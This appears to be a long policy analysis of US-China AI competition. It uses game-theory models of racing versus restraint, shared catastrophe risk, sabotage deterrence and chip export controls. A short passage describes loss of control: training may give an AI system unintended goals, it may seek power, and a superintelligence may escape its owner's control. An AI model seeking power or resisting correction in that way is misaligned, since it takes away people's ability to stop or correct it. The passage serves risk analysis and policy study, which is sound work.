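Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defence was easier than attack and when countries could tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is unclear whether AI favours defence. A model that finds weaknesses in software, for instance, helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. AI also makes the second condition hard to meet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to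 look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, which would require military systems to be visibly different, for example by using special hardware.

A state's fear also depends on how much it would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. When the United States debated whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Americans now disagree about superintelligence in much the same way. The more time a country would have to recover from a rival's breakthrough, the longer it can safely wait to see what the rival does.

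A large lead can give the leader that time, but Jervis notes that being much stronger than its rivals also lets a state exploit them, which gives them more reason to be afraid. The American advantage in compute may make restraint less risky for Washington while making Beijing more suspicious.

### Two games with different solutions

Game theorists study situations, called games, in which each side's result depends on what the other does. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race ahead in AI or hold back. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern. The games differ only in what a country gets by racing while the other holds back.

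| Country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in the trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives a country 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, since a country would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

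The countries may avoid a race if they play repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep the agreement if it values each round at more than a third as much as the one before. This requires that its rival notice cheating soon and that there be later rounds. An AI breakthrough that settled the contest would leave no chance to punish the country that made it.

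In the *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, each country prefers to do what the other does. Jervis takes the idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters needing one another to catch a stag. Any of them could leave to catch a rabbit alone, and the others would then go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others may settle for the rabbit.

Whether to hold back depends on the probability p that the rival will too. On average, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better when p is greater than two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back should race, even though both countries would most prefer that both hold back.

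Anything that improves the payoffs from cooperating relative to racing lowers this threshold. Adding 1 to the payoff for holding back together lowers it to one-half. So does adding 1 to the payoff for holding back while the rival races, or cutting 1 from the payoff for either racing alone or a mutual race. A government can also change its rival's expectations by showing restraint in ways the rival can check, which is the subject of *Demonstrating Restraint*.

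A concern about relative gains, by contrast, makes holding back harder to justify. When one country races alone in the trust dilemma, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. By Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a country puts on relative gains, the racer values this outcome at 3 + 3k and the other country values it at −3k. Holding back is then better only if p, the probability that the other country also holds back, exceeds 2/3 + k. If k is 0.1, the threshold rises from about 67 to 77 percent. Once k passes one-third, racing alone is worth more than holding back together, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

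In the earlier example, the leader would turn down a trade only if its k was above 2. Here, a much smaller concern about falling behind is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because a country that races gets so far ahead of one that doesn't. Two governments could therefore sensibly keep trading while refusing to slow down.

### Is AI competition a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong argue that competition over AI differs from a race in the kind of prize at stake. In a race, they write, only one side can enjoy the prize, and neither can easily keep the other from it. A company can shut people out of an AI model, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one person's use of a model leaves it available to everyone else, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They think the United States and China would both gain from trade and from talking to each other, which could keep either from overestimating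 a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict.

Whether the two countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes, not on what the prize is. Many people can use the same AI model at once, but a country might still do best by having a stronger model than anyone else, and then the game could be a prisoner's dilemma.

Babic and Wong also illustrate a race with a film scene in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In this game of Chicken, the worst outcome is for both to keep going, so a driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve. Americans who favour racing usually think instead that the worst outcome for the United States is to stop while China continues, so showing that AI is unlike a game of Chicken does not answer their argument.

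*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion under some conditions. In its model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that spends less on reducing risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of going faster, both speed up, though both would be better off if neither did. If the risks seem larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. The assumption that only one country develops AGI makes being first more valuable. If the other could develop it a few months later, as Chinese companies have done with earlier models, being first might be worth much less.

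The result depends heavily on the payoffs that researchers choose. In *Against racing to AGI*, the matrix becomes a stag hunt when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. None of these payoffs comes from measuring what American or Chinese leaders want. The chance of a disaster that would harm both sides also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a low risk leads only to racing, a moderate risk allows either racing or restraint, and a high risk leads only to restraint.

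The governments' behaviour does not settle the question either, because two distrustful countries would race in both games. A government's claim that it would slow down if its rival did is also weak evidence, because in both games a country is better off when its rival holds back, and so has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. The best test would be to find out what each government would do if it were certain the other had stopped.

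Officials comparing their options may overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether Britain and Russia should build railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would. An American plan that considers only which country will win the AI race also leaves out mutual restraint.

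The two countries may also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower that must each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. In the model, a smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

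A single label is unlikely to fit every part of AI. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the competition consists of two contests with different rules. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as games in which both sides mainly need to agree on the same choice.

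Babic and Wong are most convincing about preventing mistakes. Neither government has much to gain from letting the other misread an accident as an attack, so each should be willing to keep communication open if the other does. They are least convincing about military AI, where a country might gain a great deal by moving ahead alone. If that is right, reassurance could be enough to prevent mistakes, but limits on weapons would also need inspections and penalties for cheating.

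### What each side gains and risks

A leading power can choose differently for each technology. Under *openness*, it lets chips, models, research and people move with few limits. Under *restriction*, it blocks many of them. Under *limited cooperation*, it works with its rival on a few shared problems, such as preventing accidents, and withholds what would most strengthen the rival. Even limited cooperation has risks, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the danger that joint safety work will help a rival catch up or reveal secrets.

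| Policy | Leading power may gain | Leading power risks | Rising power may gain | Rising power risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sales, skilled people and a rival that relies on its products | A smaller lead, including in military uses | Better technology, sooner and at lower cost | Dependence on a supplier that may later cut it off |
| Restriction | Time and, for a while, a larger lead | Lost sales and a rival that builds its own industry | Less foreign competition for its own companies | Slower progress and higher costs |
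| Limited cooperation | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings, with most of its lead intact | Leaks, or safety methods that also make the rival stronger | Safety knowledge and a say in the rules | Exposure of its weaknesses, or rules that keep it in second place |

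## Does a danger shared by both sides change the calculation?

When Japanese companies took over the memory-chip market in the 1980s, they hurt their American rivals, but their chips were no danger to Japan. By contrast, if a developer lost control of a very capable AI system, the system could harm every country, including the developer's own. A government that races ahead may therefore be endangering its own people, which could give it a selfish reason to hold back.

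*Loss of control* means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts in unintended ways. *The Manhattan Trap* describes how this could happen. Developers may give a system goals that leave out something important, or training may produce goals other than the ones they chose. A capable enough system might then seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that governments racing towards AGI ignore the possibility because they assume that whoever builds AGI will control it.

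*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing could make loss of control more likely in several ways. Safety researchers learn a great deal from studying the newest models, and if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation before the next. Companies in a close race are also likely to move staff and computing power from safety to performance. Tests for dangerous abilities help only if a developer is willing to stop when a model fails them. Legislatures can't pass good laws much faster just because the technology is moving faster.

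### How the danger changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section gave a country a payoff of 4 if both sides held back, 5 if it raced alone, 2 if both raced and 0 if it held back while its rival raced. Now suppose that any racing, by one side or both, causes a catastrophe with probability q, and that the catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 10. Each country then loses 10q on average unless both hold back.

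| Country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 − 10q |
| Race | 5 − 10q | 2 − 10q |

If q is below 10 percent, racing alone is still worth more than 4, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 percent, a country that trusts its rival does better by holding back, so the game becomes a trust dilemma.

How much trust it needs depends on q. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p − 10q(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2 − 10q. Holding back is better when p is greater than 2/(1 + 10q).

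| Chance of catastrophe (q) | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | No probability is high enough |
| 20% | 3 | More than 67% |
| 40% | 1 | More than 40% |
| 60% | −1 | More than 29% |

A country that is certain its rival will race should race too, however large q is. The rival's racing already exposes the country to the danger, so by holding back it would only give up the 2 points it could get by racing.

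That conclusion depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that one racer brings a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and two bring 45 percent. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth −2 and racing is worth −2.5, so the country should hold back even if it doesn't trust its rival. With these payoffs, holding back against a racing rival is better whenever the second racer adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If each racer had an independent chance q of causing the catastrophe, the second would add more than 20 points when q was between about 28 and 72 percent.

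The loss of 10 from a catastrophe is also arbitrary. If the loss were 100, the game would become a trust dilemma once q passed 1 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that people who expect the largest prize from AI should also expect the largest danger. A superintelligence that could overpower any army, as supporters of racing often predict, would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. To get that far ahead of its rivals, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. In the example, raising the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 8 would make a country willing to race alone until q reached 40 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe also rose from 10 to 40, the limit would fall back to 10 percent.

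Each country in the example counts its own loss but ignores its rival's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this neglect of others' losses from two other motives for racing, impatience and the contest itself. The two racers also ignore what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. India, for example, is too far behind to have much influence over a race between the United States and China, but would share the damage.

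### What the published models assume

In the best-known early model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, teams compete to build powerful AI first and can gain speed by skimping on safety. As Roussel and colleagues explain, competition pushes the teams to take more risks, especially when they are close together in the race. Having more teams also increases the danger, as does knowing too much about a rival's progress. But the model treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy, which makes racing look more attractive than it would if people feared extinction more than defeat.

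Later models differ mainly in their assumptions about what causes the danger. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption as the worked example, that both countries suffer a shared harm if either speeds up. A country's gain from speeding up is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and a country that speeds up while the other does not raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. The gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so mutual restraint can last if the shared harm is above 1.2. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger and that the two countries might see the danger differently, but their model leaves out both possibilities.

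*Against racing to AGI* changes the payoffs one at a time. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. The dangers of AI lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The game becomes a stag hunt only after the paper adds the benefits of cooperation described earlier.

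The danger has less effect in that argument than in the worked example because it does not reduce the payoff for racing alone. If a single racer is also dangerous, the danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even without doubts about the prize. The paper may also understate the danger because it sets aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

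*The Manhattan Trap* gives mutual restraint a value of 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (Its table could be read with the last two values swapped, but only this reading fits its text.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance, about 11 percent, that its rival will do the same. This is why the paper argues that imperfect inspections could be enough. But the threshold is low because mutual restraint is valued at 10, and a country that expected less from it would want stronger evidence that its rival was holding back.

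*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic result. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) is a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so both countries reduce it to the minimum. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but its formula leaves out what a country would lose in a catastrophe. Even without rivalry (ψ = 0), each country would want as much capability as possible and would still neglect safety. The result therefore shows only how governments would behave if they ignored the danger.

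| Model | Source of the danger | Do leader and follower choose differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams that skimp on safety | They can, because teams differ in ability | Rivals take more risks, especially when they are close |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Any race, through war, loss of control or concentrated power | No | Trust dilemma |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Mainly a mutual race | No | Stag hunt, once cooperation brings enough benefits |
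| Abraham and colleagues | Either country speeding up | No | Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma, depending on the shared cost |
| Roussel and colleagues | A winner that raced | Yes | Four possible outcomes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The best model getting ahead of safety research | Yes | Racing, restraint or either, depending on the risk |
| Catalini and colleagues | Both countries neglecting safety | No | Both cut safety to the minimum |

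### What a lead changes

Only some of these models can describe a contest in which one side is ahead. Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that "pauses" has none. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the results below. The clear leader in the second row has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

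| Rivals | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Cost below 1.6 | Cost of 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race, depending on trust | Cost above 8.9 |
| Clear leader | Cost below 1.4 | Cost of 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | Cost above 3.6 |

In this model, a clear lead removes the need for trust. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, but the follower may still be tempted to overtake it. The follower gives up only if it thinks losing control would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Someone who takes extinction seriously would probably put that ratio far higher, and both countries would then pause.

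"Pause" is a misleading word here, though, because a country that pauses in the model can still reach superintelligence first, only more slowly and safely. The clear leader would still win about 62 percent of the time if it paused while the follower raced. A leader that stopped work completely would lose its advantage and eventually the race, so the results support careful development more than a halt.

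In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competitors can change speed. The paper was written after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Safety research in the model advances at a steady speed, slower than the fastest possible AI development. The danger begins when the most advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research, and it continues until safety research catches up, even if development stops.

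In the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, which adds no danger because the leader has already reached that level. The leader may slow to the speed of safety research, stop and wait, or race a little further and then stop. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much by waiting. At moderate levels of risk, slowing down also makes sense only if the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up. In one numerical example, a leader that slows against a rival that never will ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, a small loss but enough to make a purely self-interested leader race. When the risk is high enough, though, a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because a short period of safety is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

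In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a developer that moves only as fast as safety research gives up less progress. If safety research speeds up from half to nine-tenths of the maximum speed of AI development, the level of risk at which perpetual racing stops being an equilibrium falls to one-fifth of what it was. A government that wants its rival to slow down might therefore benefit from helping with the rival's safety research.

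Hidden progress, by contrast, makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose two developers agree to move at half speed, and one secretly moves at full speed. If its rival notices only after six months, the cheater has gained a lead of three months of full-speed work. Letting outsiders inspect unreleased models would shorten that delay. In the 2016 model, knowing more about rivals makes teams take more risks, which seems to be a reason against inspections, but those teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Information is more useful when competitors can react to cheating.

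Fudenberg and Koh model competition between companies that care only about profits, though they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments should find restraint easier, because they would also consider the deaths a disaster would cause. But a government may care more than a company about staying ahead.

### Reasons to race anyway

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and still think the safest course is for a careful country to develop advanced AI first. They argue that a country with a large lead could build a very capable model, stop to make it safe and continue before anyone catches up. According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing also argue that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, and that those models may themselves become good safety researchers.

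A short lead weakens this argument. If the United States is three months ahead and slows to half speed, China will catch up in six months if it continues at full speed. Six months may well not be enough to solve the control problem. To get a longer lead, the United States might first have to go faster and accept more risk, which would offset some of the safety the lead is supposed to provide. The argument is stronger for a leader that is already far ahead and would use the time for safety.

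A large lead may also make war more likely, because of the commitment problem described earlier. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a rival has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, racing will not give the United States much of a lead. If China can't steal them, it may turn to force.

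The danger may also be small, in which case racing would be the sensible choice in most of these models. The 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues use is an estimate based on expert surveys. In the survey data they cite, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction, but median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 percent. At 5 percent, two equal rivals in their model would have to consider losing control 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 1.6 times, before a joint pause became possible. The increase is not larger because racing with less risk also adds less speed. A small risk therefore weakens the case for restraint but does not end it if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

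A large shared danger does not guarantee restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that harms everyone does not affect a country's decision about when to move, because the country would suffer the same harm whichever side caused it. The same is true in the worked example when the rival is certain to race. The argument is strongest when a country thinks the catastrophe will happen whatever it does, and weaker when the country's restraint would make its rival less likely to race or would lower the total risk.

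*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would build it, despite the risk to humanity. This argument is often summarized as "if we don't build it, they will", a claim that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes. In the example, the United States should stop if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, so whether racing is sensible depends on how far American choices can change Chinese ones.

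Governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington thinks q is 20 percent and Beijing thinks it is 5 percent, Beijing would race even if it were sure Washington would hold back, because it would expect 4.5 from racing alone and only 4 from mutual restraint. Knowing this, Washington should race too, even though it fears a catastrophe more. For both to hold back, each government must believe that the danger is large and know that the other believes it. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about the United States and China.

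Roussel and colleagues see signs that concern is growing, including letters from prominent researchers, opinion polls and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and these signs do not show that either the United States or China thinks the danger justifies giving up an advantage. Critics of a pause point instead to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

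### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries might hold back even without trusting each other if each could stop the other from winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

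*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country would fear a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If it saw such a project under way, it would try to disable it, first through secret sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical attacks on data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would gain much by starting. The paper does not call for attacks on AI projects. It presents this standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as a situation that may soon exist anyway, and argues that governments should manage it carefully to avoid escalation.

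Sabotage can change the game even when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the worked example, racing alone is worth 4.5 when q is 5 percent, more than the 4 from mutual restraint. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, and a stopped project was worth nothing, racing alone would be worth 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, and a country would prefer mutual restraint. The threat of sabotage also protects a country that holds back, because it can try to stop a rival that cheats.

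*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that for the threat to work, countries need clear red lines, a way to see when a rival crosses them, and both the ability and the will to respond. Security at AI projects must also keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet leave enough openings for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Developers have no obvious reason to leave such openings, and better security would close them.

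*Against racing to AGI* raises other objections. Sabotage is more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it, because destroying a data centre does not destroy the ideas behind a model, and researchers will keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power or with computers spread over many places. Cyberattacks have also rarely done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. If AI companies became hard to hack, governments could threaten only missile strikes, and a government that misjudged what its rival was doing in a data centre might start a war.

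A threat can also restrain a government only if the government believes it. If Beijing did not think that superintelligence would be decisive, it might not expect Washington to attack a Chinese project and might cross a line without realising it. Each government would want AI systems that could watch and sabotage the other side, and systems built for that purpose might be harder to control. Yet the extra time gained through deterrence could help safety researchers and diplomats. The paper leaves open whether deterrence would be more or less likely than a race to lead to nuclear war.

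Sabotage seems most useful as an emergency measure against a project that is clearly close to something dangerous. It is a poor basis for lasting peace because it becomes less reliable as AI training gets cheaper and easier to hide.

A country could also prepare for a bad outcome without trying to control the speed of development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-based weapons, whether progress is fast or slow. One advantage of this approach is that the two governments don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. It should work better against an aggressive rival than against loss of control, because a resilient industry is little help if people can't stop a system that is more capable than their defences.

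## Can the leading power keep its lead by restricting chips?

A leading power that doubts its rival will hold back can try to slow the rival down. Since 2022 the United States has done this mainly with *export controls*, government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The controls mainly target the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. A rival can copy a published idea in a few months but not a chip, and very few companies make the best chips.

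### How a chokepoint works

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that economic networks often grow around a few hubs, whereas many writers on globalisation expected trade and the internet to spread power more widely. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through the messaging system SWIFT because nearly all other banks use it. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. Farrell and Newman call shutting a rival out the "chokepoint effect" and using hubs in either way "weaponized interdependence".

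*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A government that cuts off supplies to bargain must be willing to restore them once it gets what it asked for, while one that wants to keep its rival weak does not plan to restore them. The United States limits chip exports mostly to keep China weaker, while China has limited mineral exports mostly to win concessions.

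The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Only Nvidia is American, but the US government claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. It extended that claim to more goods in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

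Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, not just the largest share of a market, because customers can otherwise turn to someone else. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

### What Washington has restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the rules, has changed them often.

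| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered sales in other countries to companies with Chinese headquarters |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would drop |
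| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, in place of near-certain refusal |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres abroad that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies, and for chip sales to five more countries |

BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to stop China from buying advanced computing chips or making advanced chips that matter for military advantage. The early rules limited chip performance, and Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the limits. It made the H800 after the first rules and the much slower H20 after the limits were tightened in 2023.

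The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could buy. The government never enforced it and formally removed it only in November 2026.

The January 2026 rule instead relaxed the limits on China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half the number that American customers receive. If Americans bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those 500,000 chips would have about six times the compute of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

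Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling the H200 to China under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, had said before the rule came out that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

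In November Washington tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there could sell computing time to customers in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Sales to those four countries and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

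The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have roughly the same peak speed as H100s, so even a training run famous for using little computing power would have needed nearly three times the limit. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected data centres. That setup would be poor for training a large model but could be enough to run one for customers.

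It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to restrict rentals of computing capacity. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover them, and it had asked Congress for a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. The administration is also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. A week later, Trump helped Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia.

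### China's own chokepoints

In December 2024, soon after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. China also put graphite exports under stricter review. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for exports of seven rare earths, and it widened these controls in October.

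*Weaponizing Interdependence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think-tank, reports that China's controls on rare earths threatened to shut down American car production and slow military production. China also stopped buying many American goods, which hurt farmers. Under this pressure, Washington cut its tariffs and narrowed some export limits it had proposed. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* recounts that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. Its author, Henry Farrell, and Abraham Newman now argue that the United States must adjust to a world in which other powers control chokepoints too.

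After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still applies its general licensing rules and bans sales for American military use, so it can restore the wider ban quickly.

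China's leverage varies by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. By Fishman's test, gallium is a strong chokepoint, but antimony is one only if China's share of refining is much larger than its share of mining.

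Washington has kept its chip controls despite China's leverage over minerals. When the November 2026 rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade with other countries. It threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned in The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that restoring the rare earth controls would wreck the trade truce. Using the ban again would also give the United States and its partners more reason to develop mines and refineries elsewhere, which they are already trying to do.

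### Signs that the controls bind

The United States has about seven times as much installed AI compute as China, and Chinese researchers report that shortages limit their experiments. But some of that gap would exist without any controls, because American companies have far more money to spend on data centres. The effect of the controls depends on how many more chips China would have if it could buy freely, which nobody can observe directly.

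*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of chips above and below the export control thresholds. The best restricted chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the best unrestricted one. Allowing sales of the H200 would cut the gap to 3.54 times. A buyer could make up for part of either gap by using more chips, but would need more electricity, more space and more connections between the chips.

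A fixed limit becomes stricter as technology improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the computing speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. If that pace continues and the limit stays the same, a 3.54-fold gap would grow back to 23.6-fold in about four years. The January 2026 rule is therefore a smaller concession than it first appears, as long as later governments don't raise the limit.

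Restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably matter more in the long run than restrictions on finished chips. A smuggler can hide a chip in a suitcase, but ASML's most advanced machines are the size of a bus and need the company's engineers to maintain them. ASML has not delivered one to a Chinese chipmaker. China's factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but they have to repeat more steps, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. This helps explain why Huawei has struggled to match Nvidia in either the number or the efficiency of its chips.

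### Ways around the controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that controls on hardware are futile. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and trained on H20 chips, which export rules then allowed. They estimate the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which is generous because its peak speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the usual 80, and memory is often the tighter limit when a model is too large to fit on one chip.

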